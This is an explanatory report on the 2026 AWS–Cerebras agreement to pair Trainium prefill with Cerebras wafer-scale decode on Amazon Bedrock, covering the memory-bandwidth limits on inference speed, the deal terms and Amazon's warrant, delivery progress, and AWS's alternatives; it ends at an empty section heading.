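# What the March 2026 AWS deal means for Cerebras and for AWS's inference strategy

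## Why memory speed limits how fast a model can answer

Cerebras Systems, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California, makes processors that each take up a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other chipmakers cut into dozens of chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, designs its own AI chip, Trainium. On March 13, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that the two companies would combine their hardware to run language models in AWS data centers. Trainium would process the customer's prompt, and the Cerebras machine would generate the answer. The work is divided this way because of how a language model produces text, which is also central to most arguments about the deal's value.

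Customers reach the combined system through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for calling AI models over the internet. A customer's program sends a prompt to Bedrock and gets text back. AWS owns and runs the machines, so a company can buy faster answers without knowing which chip produces them. Many of those machines contain AWS's own chips, which include Trainium. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) lists open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen among the Bedrock workloads for which AWS tuned Trainium's software.

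### Prefill and decode

The hardware stores a language model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a programmer might paste in 10,000 tokens of code, ask for a correction, and get a reply of 1,000 tokens.

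The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. For a 10,000-token prompt, the chip fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to every token before fetching the next block, so each weight is used in thousands of multiplications. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens prefill to training, which also processes many tokens together and is well suited to today's AI chips. During prefill, the model stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. This cache grows with the length of the text and must be sent over a network if a different machine writes the answer.

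In the next phase, decode, the model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. For every one of the 1,000 tokens, the chip must read all the weights again, along with the KV cache. With a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how long this takes on an older graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). The GPU reads memory at 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), so reading the model takes 70 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes half a millisecond.

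Faster arithmetic would not speed up this user's answer. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that, in chips that specialize in decode, a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

### Two machines and their memory

Most AI chips keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. HBM holds a lot of data, but all of it has to enter the processor through connections along the edge. The alternative is SRAM, memory built into the processor, where data sits next to the circuits that need it and many small banks can deliver it at the same time. However, SRAM takes up a lot of chip area. According to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, SRAM fills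 half of the silicon on a Cerebras wafer, yet the whole wafer holds only a little more than one modern stack of HBM.

Trainium3, an HBM chip that AWS uses for both training and inference, began shipping in December 2025. Each chip has eight cores and 144 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.9 TB/s. Up to 144 chips form one UltraServer, in which every chip can exchange data with every other. A full UltraServer has 20.7 TB of memory, 706 TB/s of combined bandwidth and a peak of 362 quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format, or about 2.5 quadrillion per chip. In December 2026 AWS unveiled Trainium3SR, a version for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

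The Cerebras CS-3 is a cabinet 16 rack units high, built around a single wafer, the WSE-3. Cerebras' product page, *CS-3 System*, lists 900,000 cores, 44 GB of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second (21,000 TB/s), more than 4,000 times that of one Trainium3. The system's external connection is much slower and can send or receive 1.2 terabits per second (150 GB/s). According to Patel and colleagues, a single Trainium3 has eight times as much bandwidth just for communicating with neighboring chips. Cerebras also advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second, but Xie and colleagues point out that this figure applies only if the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve a zero. Otherwise, the figure is 15.6 quadrillion.

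### The ceiling for one user

The speed at which one user receives tokens, the output speed, has a simple upper limit when reading memory takes longer than everything else:

output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this bound to compare chips. The bytes in the bound are the weights plus the user's KV cache, and for a short conversation the weights are nearly all of them.

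A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. One with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each occupies 70 GB and fits on one Trainium3. At 4.9 TB/s, the chip can read those 70 GB from memory 70 times per second, which limits it to 70 tokens per second, so the programmer's 1,000-token answer takes at least 14 seconds. Prefill for the 10,000-token prompt needs about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 quadrillion operations. At the chip's peak rate, that takes a little over half a second, a twenty-fifth of the time for the answer, even though the prompt is ten times as long. During decode, the arithmetic for each token takes less than 0.06 of the 14 milliseconds, so the chip's calculating circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

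Memory speed also limits every other HBM chip when it is used on its own. For a model of the same size, at two bytes per parameter, Patel and Singh put the maximum at 24 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 and 57 on the newer B200.

The model is too big for one Cerebras wafer, so it needs two, each holding half of the layers (the successive steps of calculation that every token passes through). The layers have to run in order, so the second wafer can only start when the first has finished, and it adds memory but no speed for a single user. Reading 70 GB at 21 petabytes per second takes 3.3 microseconds, which sets a ceiling of 300,000 tokens per second.

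| One token, 70 billion parameters at one byte each | One Trainium3 | WSE-3 (two wafers, one after the other) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 14 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic, at peak rate | 0.06 milliseconds | 9 microseconds |
| Ceiling from reading alone | 70 tokens per second | 300,000 tokens per second |
| Ceiling from arithmetic alone | 18,000 tokens per second | 110,000 tokens per second |

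On the wafer, then, the order has reversed. There is so much bandwidth that arithmetic runs out first, even in decode.

### Where the time goes on a wafer

Nobody gets 110,000 tokens per second either. When it opened its inference service in August 2024, Cerebras (2024) advertised 450 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model of this size from Meta. A later release reached 2,100. Cerebras credited rewritten software, among other changes, and conceded that the first version had used only a fraction of the wafer's bandwidth. That is good evidence that memory was no longer the bottleneck: speed rose more than fourfold on the same generation of wafer. (Cerebras spreads this model over four wafers, which suggests two bytes per parameter and would halve the reading ceiling to 150,000. The gap hardly changes.)

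Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for data to travel. The system splits each layer's calculation among many cores, which must combine their partial results before the next step can start. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, models the time per token as the longer of the arithmetic time and the reading time, plus synchronization delays, which the hardware cannot overlap with other work. The study assumes that each layer has three such delays and that a wafer designed for the purpose could reduce each one to 800 nanoseconds.

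Llama 70B has 80 layers. On those assumptions, it pauses 240 times per token, for a total of 192 microseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for the arithmetic and 3.3 for reading from memory. This lowers the limit to about 5,000 tokens per second. The figure is rough because the wafer in the Nvidia study is hypothetical, not the WSE-3, but it is in the right range. Doubling the bandwidth alone would barely help, because reading takes so little of the total time. Communication between wafers and ordinary software overhead add further delay.

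*WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes inference software written for the WSE-2, the previous Cerebras wafer, which has 40 GB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 22 petabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter reached 2,700 tokens per second, while the limit set by memory bandwidth alone would be nearly 1.4 million. Enlarging the grid of cores from 420 by 420 to 660 by 660 reduced the speed to about 2,240 tokens per second because results had to travel further. Each core has only 48 kilobytes of memory, so one block of cores can hold only some of the model's layers. The blocks therefore take turns working, which cut the use of the chip about fivefold. A 72-billion-parameter model would not fit on the wafer, so *WaferLLM* estimates its speed from a subset of its layers, at 840 tokens per second.

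Davies and colleagues hold that speeds on the order of 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms, while He and colleagues think that better cores could take a wafer past that mark. The two views may be closer than they look, because smaller models tend to have fewer layers and so a higher speed limit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers, and with the same 800-nanosecond pauses its limit would be around 13,000 tokens per second. A model with 80 layers could not reach such speeds without much shorter pauses.

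The same effect appears, more mildly, on GPUs. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips. On one of the models, the slow L4 reached 81 percent of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27 percent. The H100 was about four times as fast as the L4 despite having eleven times the bandwidth. Part of the loss was the time the host computer needs to launch each of the many small programs that make up a layer. This delay is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of the total time when memory is faster. When Chen had the chip replay the programs as one recorded sequence, the H100 sped up by 26 percent and the L4 by 3 percent.

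So a bandwidth advantage of several thousand times gives users a far smaller gain in speed. This is consistent with the March announcement, in which AWS's David Brown promised inference "an order of magnitude faster" than what was then available. The CS-3's successor, the CS-4, keeps the same wafer and the same 44 GB of memory but doubles the clock speed, and SemiAnalysis expects the doubled bandwidth to nearly double the output speed. If that happens, bandwidth may not be the reason, since a faster clock also speeds up the arithmetic and should shorten the time data takes to cross the wafer.

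### How HBM systems go faster

A ceiling of 70 tokens per second applies to one Trainium3 working alone, and AWS has several ways around it.

The most direct approach is to spread every layer over many chips. Each chip stores and reads only its own slice of the weights, so the bandwidths add up. On a full UltraServer of 144 chips, dividing the combined bandwidth of 706 TB/s by 70 GB of weights gives a ceiling of about 10,000 tokens per second. But the chips must combine their results several times per layer, over cables and switches, and here too the delays limit the speed. Ma and Patterson explain that the messages in decode are small and frequent, so how quickly a message arrives matters more than how much data the link can carry. Davies and colleagues calculated limits for Llama 70B on chips with 4 TB/s each. Eight chips could give one user 486 tokens per second, 32 chips about 1,200,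 and 128 chips about 2,100, which is a little over four times the speed with sixteen times as many chips.

That last number happens to equal the speed Cerebras reported for the same model on its wafers. But it is a theoretical limit that excludes software overhead, while Cerebras's figure is the speed of a working service.

Another method, speculative decoding, gets more than one token out of each reading of the weights. A small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt, and keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one. If it keeps three tokens per pass on average, it reads its weights a third as often, though the guessing takes some time. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. The method also helps systems that don't rely on HBM, and the Cerebras release that reached 2,100 tokens per second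 used it.

Model designers can also reduce the amount of data a chip must read for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Patel and Singh's table lists Mixtral 8×7B with 46.7 billion parameters, of which it uses 12.9 billion per token. At one byte per parameter, reading only those 12.9 billion would raise the single-chip ceiling on Trainium3 from about 105 tokens per second to 380. All the experts must still stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, so these models suit HBM, which has greater capacity, better than SRAM. Storing each weight in fewer bits also reduces the data to be read. Trainium3 has circuits for 4-bit weights, which AWS says double the rate at which it loads them, so the 70 tokens per second in the example would become 140.

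### One user's speed and everyone's

Serving one person at a time is wasteful, because the chip can apply each block of weights it loads from memory to the next token of many conversations. Operators call this batching, and it raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second that a system produces for all its users.

Serving more users at once makes each one wait longer. All users share the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, and the chip must read every cache at each step. In the running example, the weights leave 74 GB free on a Trainium3. At about 4,000 tokens per conversation, Llama 70B's cache takes about 1.3 GB, so 55 users fit. With 55 users, the chip reads twice as much per step as it does with one. Each user's maximum speed falls from 70 tokens per second to 34, while total throughput rises from 70 to almost 1,900. Two wafers have 18 GB left after the weights,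 enough for 13 such users.

The trade-off between speed per user and total output is greater in larger systems. For the 128-chip system above, Davies and colleagues calculated that one user could get 2,100 tokens per second, or the system could produce 822,000 in total with each user getting 42. The first reduction from top speed gains by far the most efficiency for the speed lost. They found that lowering the output speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second multiplies the tokens produced per watt by nearly 30, because a batch of users then shares the system that one user had alone.

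SRAM machines gain less from slowing down because they run out of memory for conversations early. At low output speeds, the same study rates them almost ten times less cost-effective than HBM designs for a model of this size. Nvidia sells HBM chips and had an interest in that result, but Xie and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the wafer's speed, agree with its direction. They estimate that the price of 24 CS-3 systems would buy five racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 20 TB of HBM per rack. The 24 wafers together hold about 1 TB.

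## What AWS and Cerebras agreed, and what had been delivered by December 2026

The March 13, 2026 announcement covered two products, both of which AWS planned to sell through Bedrock. The first runs open models and Nova, Amazon's own family of models, on Cerebras machines. This requires AWS to install machines that Cerebras was already running in its own cloud. The second product is much harder to build because it splits every request between AWS's Trainium chips, which handle prefill, and Cerebras's CS-3, which handles decode. The companies were still building it in March.

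### Two products with two dates

Cerebras (2026) separated the two most clearly, in a blog post published the same day. AWS was deploying CS-3 systems in its data centers to serve the models, and the companies were also collaborating on the joint system, where the KV cache travels from Trainium to the wafer over the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's high-speed link between servers. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras’ wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026), EFA lets data bypass the host server's operating system, which saves time on each transfer. SiliconANGLE also expected the joint system to make models write five times as fast. Cerebras had instead promised five times as much high-speed capacity from the same hardware footprint, which would let AWS serve more users at the same speed but would not give any one of them a faster answer.

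AWS and Cerebras intended to support both the joint system and the ordinary arrangement, in which the wafers read the prompt and write the answer. Cerebras recommended the joint system for large, stable workloads. It expected most customers to want the ordinary arrangement as well, because the balance between reading and writing varies from task to task. A split system has a fixed number of chips for each stage, so some sit idle when the balance shifts.

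Oddly, Amazon gave the harder product the earlier date. It said the joint system would launch "in the next couple of months", and open models and Nova would come to Cerebras hardware "later this year". It did not name a model for the joint system to run in the meantime. Cerebras's post instead described the plain service as already under way and promised results "in the coming months". AWS may have meant to open the joint system to a few customers first and add more models later, but neither company said so.

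Amazon did not name the open models. It also did not promise Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, although in the same announcement it described both companies as major users of Trainium and OpenAI as a user of Cerebras too. A business that has built its product on Claude would therefore gain nothing from the service as Amazon described it.

### Who owns and runs the machines

The agreement starts with a binding multi-year lease, Cerebras (2026) disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, dated May 13. AWS hosts the machines in its own data centers, on the same network as its Trainium servers. Cerebras probably still owns this first batch, since the supplier keeps title in an ordinary lease. That would make them an exception on Bedrock, which usually runs on hardware that AWS owns. The agreement also provides for AWS to buy systems.

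Customers could already buy Cerebras's inference service through AWS Marketplace, one of the sales channels listed in the company's prospectus. Marketplace is a storefront for other companies' products, and the Cerebras service sold there runs on machines outside AWS's data centers. The March deal would make AWS the first hyperscaler, or very large cloud company, to host Cerebras machines itself. A Cerebras listing on Marketplace therefore doesn't show that the Bedrock service has opened.

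Amazon also promised that Cerebras's CS-3 systems would work within Nitro, AWS's dedicated cards and pared-down control software. Nitro handles networking, storage and access separately from the processors that do customers' work, which keeps customers isolated from one another and AWS staff away from their data. Under the March plan, the CS-3 systems would get the same security and isolation as the Trainium servers beside them. This matters most to buyers such as banks and hospitals, which may already have approved Bedrock and might otherwise need to review Cerebras separately. Amazon did not explain how it would fit Nitro to a machine designed by another company.

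The companies did not disclose how many CS-3 systems AWS would install, which regions would get them, what the price per token would be, or how much the deal was worth. They also did not specify which generation of Trainium would do the prefill. Amazon mentioned Trainium3 only in a passage about how well it was selling. By contrast, the prospectus says Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI covers 750 megawatts and is worth more than $20 billion.

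### What "exclusively" covers

In Amazon's copy of the announcement, AWS is "the first cloud provider" for Cerebras's disaggregated system, which is "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". The copy that Cerebras (2026) posted for its investors has "soon" in place of "exclusively". Neither company explained the difference.

The word "first" implies that others may follow. "Exclusively" is ambiguous. It could mean that only AWS may sell a system that splits the work between Cerebras wafers and another chip. More narrowly, it could mean that AWS's own customers can use the joint system only through Bedrock, where they call a model and pay for the tokens. With most of its AI chips, AWS also lets customers rent a server and run their own software on it, but under the narrow reading nobody could rent a CS-3 by the hour.

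Either way, the sentence concerns only the joint system, so it did not stop Cerebras from selling CS-3 machines to others or serving models from its own cloud.

By November the broad reading no longer fit the facts. On November 17, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) announced that Cerebras had put a split system into production on its own cloud, with AMD graphics processors doing the prefill. Three smaller companies, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute, had access to the same technology for their own deployments, and Cerebras was inviting more. On November 12, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) had reported an agreement with Microsoft, one of AWS's largest cloud competitors.

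Still, according to the prospectus, the March terms are binding on pricing, exclusivity and minimum capacity, along with other protections for AWS. Cerebras did not describe what the exclusivity clause covers. It did say that certain other customer agreements, including OpenAI's, prevent it from selling some products and services to named competitors of the customer. If AWS has a clause of that kind, it may not name Microsoft, or it may not cover what Microsoft is buying. The clause could also have expired, or AWS could have waived it.

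These limits apply to Cerebras. The prospectus mentions no promise by AWS to use only Cerebras for fast decode, and AWS unveiled its own decode chip in December, which suggests that it had made none.

### From term sheet to contract

When the companies announced the deal, they had only a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points before lawyers draft the full contract. Term sheets are often non-binding, but this one was binding on the points above, the initial lease and a grant of warrants to AWS. The companies still had to negotiate what the prospectus calls definitive agreements, and Cerebras warned investors that the talks could fail.

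The prospectus refers to "our minimum capacity commitments to AWS", which means that Cerebras has to make a certain amount of capacity available, not that AWS has to buy a minimum amount. The firm commitment by AWS that Cerebras disclosed is the initial lease. Cerebras described the lease without giving its length in years or its value. As far as the prospectus shows, AWS can decide whether to buy or lease anything more. In the same passage, Cerebras told investors that AWS "may account for a material percentage" of its future revenue if AWS's purchases or leases grow as planned in the agreement.

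This is a much weaker commitment than OpenAI's, which covers a stated quantity of computing capacity, with deployment through 2028. AWS can try the machines at low risk because it pays for a first batch, has a claim on more if customers want them, and can stop buying if they don't. The risk for Cerebras is that it must be ready to supply machines that AWS might never order.

The companies signed the commercial agreement on June 19, fourteen weeks after the announcement. Cerebras' first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) disclosed the signing four days later, and management told investors about it on that day's earnings call. MarketBeat (2026) described the deal as a definitive agreement to deploy Cerebras in AWS data centers. Cerebras reported the terms of the warrant in detail but very little about the commercial agreement, so the amounts did not become public.

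### The warrant

Amazon holds a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 2,696,678 shares from Cerebras at a fixed price of $100 each until June 19, 2033. Amazon can buy only shares that have vested, meaning that the conditions attached to them have been met.

A tenth of the shares, 269,668, vested on the day of issue. The other 2,427,010 vest in steps as Amazon's total payments to Cerebras under the commercial agreement pass set thresholds, which Amazon has five years to reach. Cerebras did not give the thresholds in the June report, but in May it had told investors that vesting depended on purchases "substantially beyond the initial lease" and on some other triggers. If the final terms kept to that plan, the lease alone will not bring Amazon most of the shares.

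If someone bought Cerebras before Amazon had earned 60 percent of the warrant shares, the vested total would rise to that level, about 1.6 million shares. The clause protects Amazon from losing the benefit of the warrant if a new owner ends the relationship or the sale comes before Amazon has had time to spend enough.

The warrant gives Amazon hardly any influence over Cerebras. The shares carry no votes while Amazon holds them. If Amazon exercised the warrant in full, the new shares would add about 1.2 percent to the 226.5 million that Cerebras had outstanding in mid-June. The terms also limit Amazon to 4.999 percent of two of Cerebras's three classes of stock combined, although Amazon can raise that limit. The full warrant comes to less than 3 percent of those two classes, so the limit would matter only if Amazon acquired other Cerebras shares.

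Exercising the whole warrant would cost Amazon about $270 million. Cerebras shares closed at $116.77 on December 1, $16.77 above the $100 exercise price, so the gain on all the shares would be about $45 million. Only the first tenth of the shares had certainly vested, and the gain on those would be about $4.5 million. The table compares the gain at the December 1 price with the gain at $185, Cerebras's IPO price in May.

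| Portion of the warrant | Shares | Cost to exercise | Gain at $116.77 | Gain at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vested on June 19 | 269,668 | $27 million | $4.5 million | $23 million |
| Minimum after a takeover | 1,618,007 | $162 million | $27 million | $138 million |
| All shares | 2,696,678 | $270 million | $45 million | $229 million |

These figures understate what the warrant is worth, because Amazon has until 2033 to decide whether to exercise it. Each $10 rise in the share price adds $27 million to the gain on the full warrant, and if the price falls below $100, Amazon can leave the warrant unused and lose nothing. However, Amazon can exercise the warrant only for shares that have vested, and it must spend money with Cerebras to earn the rest.

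In March the companies set Amazon's price at $100 a share, 12 percent above the $89.02 that investors had paid in Cerebras's last private funding round, in January and February. OpenAI got far better terms. Its warrant covers 33.4 million shares at a price of almost zero, and if all of them vested, they would be worth about $3.9 billion at the December 1 closing price. But OpenAI has also promised to buy far more from Cerebras, and much of its warrant depends on those purchases.

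In Cerebras's accounts, the warrant works like a discount. Cerebras records the warrant's estimated value at the time of the grant as an asset, then deducts that amount from revenue as sales to Amazon come in. In June it had not finished the estimate. Without that figure and the payment thresholds, the discount per dollar of Amazon's spending cannot be calculated. At December's share price, the discount is probably too small to have decided whether a company of Amazon's size offered the service, but it gives Amazon a reason to buy more from Cerebras once it has started.

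### Promised dates and actual progress

The joint system almost certainly missed its first target date. In the prospectus dated May 13, two months after the announcement, Cerebras's founders wrote that they reached customers through their own cloud "and soon the AWS cloud". The companies were still working from the term sheet then, and signed the full agreement more than a month later. The summary of the June earnings call still describes deployment in AWS data centers as a goal of the agreement.

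In a headline in its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) listed a multi-year partnership with Amazon among the things it had "launched". "Launched" here refers to the partnership, which the companies had announced in March, and does not show that customers could use the service.

The most informative later statement came on November 17, eight months after the announcement, when Talpade named AWS among the "early-access partners" that already had Cerebras's technology for splitting the work. This shows that the project was still active and that AWS had the software it needed from Cerebras, but not that AWS had finished building the service or opened it to customers. By contrast, Cerebras described the split system on its own cloud as in production and published measurements from November 14.

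After getting access, a partner must install its prefill chips and the Cerebras systems on one network, then connect the software on both sides before it can open a service. Cerebras offers a complete package, including open-source prefill programs, for partners who want to launch quickly. It also offers a smaller kit, with only the decode software and the part that transfers the KV cache, for partners who want to use their own system for everything else. The smaller kit looks like the better match for AWS, which has its own chip, its own software for that chip and an existing service to fit them into. It would give AWS more control but also more work. Cerebras did not disclose which one AWS had chosen.

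Talpade also said that Cerebras planned to deploy split systems across hundreds of megawatts, in its own cloud and at its partners, by the end of 2027. AWS could open a small service well before then, but large capacity for the joint system may not arrive until 2027.

The plain service, open models and Nova on Cerebras hardware, was promised for "later this year," so it was not yet overdue in early December. AWS could offer it without the split system, so that system's early-access status does not show whether the plain service had begun. The companies' statements up to November 17 do not establish whether customers could call any Cerebras-backed model on Bedrock. A Bedrock documentation entry for a specific model on Cerebras hardware, with its regions and price per token, would be better evidence than another partnership announcement.

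## The view that AWS needed an outside chip for its fastest service

AWS had been shipping Trainium3 for only three months when it announced that it would add another company's processor to the same service. In Amazon's announcement, David Brown, AWS's vice president for computing and machine-learning services, called speed "a critical bottleneck" for work such as real-time coding assistance. He described a division of labor, with Trainium handling prefill and the CS-3 handling decode, in which "each system does what it's best at". On the view that AWS needed an outside chip, the company wanted to sell faster inference than chips built around HBM deliver, and in March 2026 it had no other kind of AI chip to offer.

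### A range of chips behind one service

Nafea Bshara co-founded Annapurna Labs, the chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015 and that develops Trainium. "Our job is to push the speed and lower the price," he said of the deal, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. He said AWS would keep selling cheaper options that run on Trainium alone. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, described the same split in the market, saying that customers content with slow inference would find cheaper ways to get it.

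AWS also rents out Nvidia GPUs, which many customers prefer because their software already runs on them. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argued in November 2025 that the "world will benefit from choice" in AI chips (Ndlovu, 2025, *AWS CEO Matt Garman*). With that choice, a software company could send a programmer's urgent request to the fast service, run an overnight job on Trainium, and keep an older program on Nvidia hardware. Burke (2026) writes in *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* that the fast service would be a premium tier of Bedrock, which customers could use without renting a new type of server or learning a separate programming interface.

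Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, makes the technical case in its strongest form. Trainium contributes memory capacity and the wafer contributes bandwidth, "a combination that no single chip architecture can deliver today". AWS can also shift capacity between the two as customers' prompts and answers change in length. Futurum discloses that it has worked for many technology companies, including those in the article, so its enthusiasm deserves some discount. But Nvidia, which had every reason to promote a single product, took a similar position. Ian Buck, one of its vice presidents, told Reuters that being the best at inference is "not a one chip pony" and that Nvidia used seven chips for it, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. (Nvidia sells all seven.)

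Customers' requests to coding agents are better evidence than either company's remarks. In these programs, a model reads files, runs tools and writes code over many steps. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from several agents and found that the typical request contained roughly 96,000 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. The largest model in full production on that service had 120 billion parameters, although Cerebras offered bigger ones as previews. A company relying only on that service would have had to shorten long prompts or turn away much of the coding work for which Cerebras advertises its speed. Trainium can handle the long requests and bigger models but answers more slowly.

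### What else AWS could have done

Relying on Trainium alone would have been the cheapest option and would have kept AWS independent of any new supplier, but it would have been slower. In SemiAnalysis tests published in November, Trainium3 served a 744-billion-parameter model at up to about 350 tokens per second per user. Cerebras was already running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model from OpenAI, at up to 2,000.

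That comparison favors the wafer, because Spark has only about a sixth as many parameters as the model in the Trainium3 test. For a model of more than a trillion parameters with very long prompts, Xie and colleagues expect Cerebras to deliver fewer than 1,000 tokens per second. If they are right, Cerebras's advantage over Trainium3 on the largest models could be less than threefold, far below the "order of magnitude" that Brown promised. AWS needed an outside chip most for small and medium-sized models, which fits the March plan to offer open models and Nova.

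Buying more Nvidia GPUs would not have closed the gap, because they also store models in HBM. SemiAnalysis's *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that Nvidia's B200, B300 and GB300 chips could not reach 200 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in a test with long coding sessions. All three reached that speed with prompts of 8,000 tokens. GPUs can also run faster on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis's *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* lists 448 tokens per second for the GB300 on a model with 397 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis ran these tests after March, on software that had probably improved since then, so the results may overstate the speeds AWS could have gotten from these GPUs at the time. AWS would also have paid more than twice as much per chip as for Trainium3, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, and relied more heavily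 on its largest outside supplier of AI chips.

AWS could have waited for its own fast chip, which it unveiled as part of Trainium3SR on December 1, almost nine months after the Cerebras announcement. Burke reported in March that AWS expected the Cerebras service in the second half of the year, so the deal could give AWS a head start of some months at most. The actual gain was probably smaller, because AWS was still among Cerebras's early-access partners for the joint system in mid-November. If no single chip handles every request well, as the argument from specialization holds, AWS needs a second kind of chip. But Trainium3SR shows that this chip doesn't have to come from another company, so AWS needed an outside supplier because of timing.

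The remaining option was to buy or license a fast design. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, another maker of SRAM-based chips, for $17 billion according to The American Bazaar and $20 billion according to IEEE ComSoc. Buying Cerebras would have been at least as expensive, since investors had valued it at about $23 billion in February. A new owner would also have inherited Cerebras's large obligation to OpenAI. AWS instead leased a first batch of Cerebras machines, which gave it access to the same hardware for a small fraction of that price.

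AWS could also buy Groq chips from Nvidia. Each holds 500 megabytes of SRAM, so matching the 44 GB on one Cerebras wafer takes 88 chips. Xie and colleagues estimate that about 50 Groq chips cost roughly as much as one Cerebras system, around $1 million, so the wafer holds more memory for the money. But the Groq chip is much easier to connect to others, with an external link of 9.6 terabits per second, compared with 1.2 for the entire wafer.

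AWS took this option too. Buck said that AWS's latest order from Nvidia included Groq chips, which AWS planned to use for inference together with six other Nvidia chips. He gave no quantity. Within a week, AWS had therefore committed to two outside designs for fast decode, one from Cerebras and one from Nvidia. This fits the view that AWS lacked a fast chip and wanted one soon, but it fits less well with the idea that only Cerebras could have supplied what AWS needed.

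The Cerebras machines are also harder to cool than Nvidia's. Burke wrote that AWS could install them in standard racks across its data centers. But according to Xie and colleagues, a CS-3 needs about 4 liters of coolant per minute for each kilowatt, compared with 1.5 for Nvidia's reference design, so the operator has to install larger pumps and pipes. At Cerebras's Oklahoma site, the coolant enters the machine at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks accept coolant at up to 45°C and need chillers for less of the year. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to bring the flow rate close to Nvidia's figure.

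### How the joint system keeps Trainium busy

Because Trainium handles prefill in the joint system, a customer who pays for Cerebras's speed there also uses Amazon's chip.

How much work this creates depends on the prompt. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions with coding agents. In its first set of sessions, the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). That 320-to-1 ratio overstates how much input needs processing, because an agent resends nearly the same text at each step and the system can keep the KV cache from the step before. Quilici and colleagues report that the cache already covers more than 95 percent of the input. At exactly 95 percent, Trainium would process about 7,100 new tokens and the wafer would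 generate 444. Each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic in both stages, so Trainium would do about sixteen times as much arithmetic as the wafer.

Most of the arithmetic is in prefill, but decode can still take most of the time. This helps explain an apparent contradiction in Burke's article, which relays Cerebras's view that coding agents are heavy on prefill and later describes agents' work as heavy on decode.

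Trainium gets this work only when a request goes through the joint system, and Cerebras expected most customers to want the ordinary arrangement as well. The Cerebras machine doesn't need Trainium for prefill. AMD's GPUs do that job in Cerebras's own cloud, according to Talpade, and racks of GB300 chips do it under the partnership that Cerebras and Nvidia announced on December 1 (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). AWS could have used GPUs for prefill too. In March it announced software that moves the KV cache across its own network in clusters combining Nvidia GPUs and Trainium in any proportion (AWS, 2026). It chose Trainium for prefill because it preferred its own chip.

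Trainium had large customers without Cerebras. Anthropic had named AWS its primary training partner and used Trainium to train and run Claude. By October, Anthropic was running its commercial service on Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). Project Rainier, the supercomputer Amazon built with Anthropic, was designed around hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips. OpenAI had committed to using 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS for its most advanced models and for a service called the Stateful Runtime Environment.

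Those 2 gigawatts are more than two and a half times the 750 megawatts that OpenAI ordered from Cerebras. OpenAI is in effect assembling the same range, with a large amount of Trainium and a smaller amount of very fast hardware. Prefill for a first leased batch of CS-3 systems is probably a minor use of Trainium compared with commitments of this size. The joint design matters to AWS more for keeping Trainium in the premium service, where another company's chip might otherwise have handled the whole request.

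### What a token costs on Trainium3

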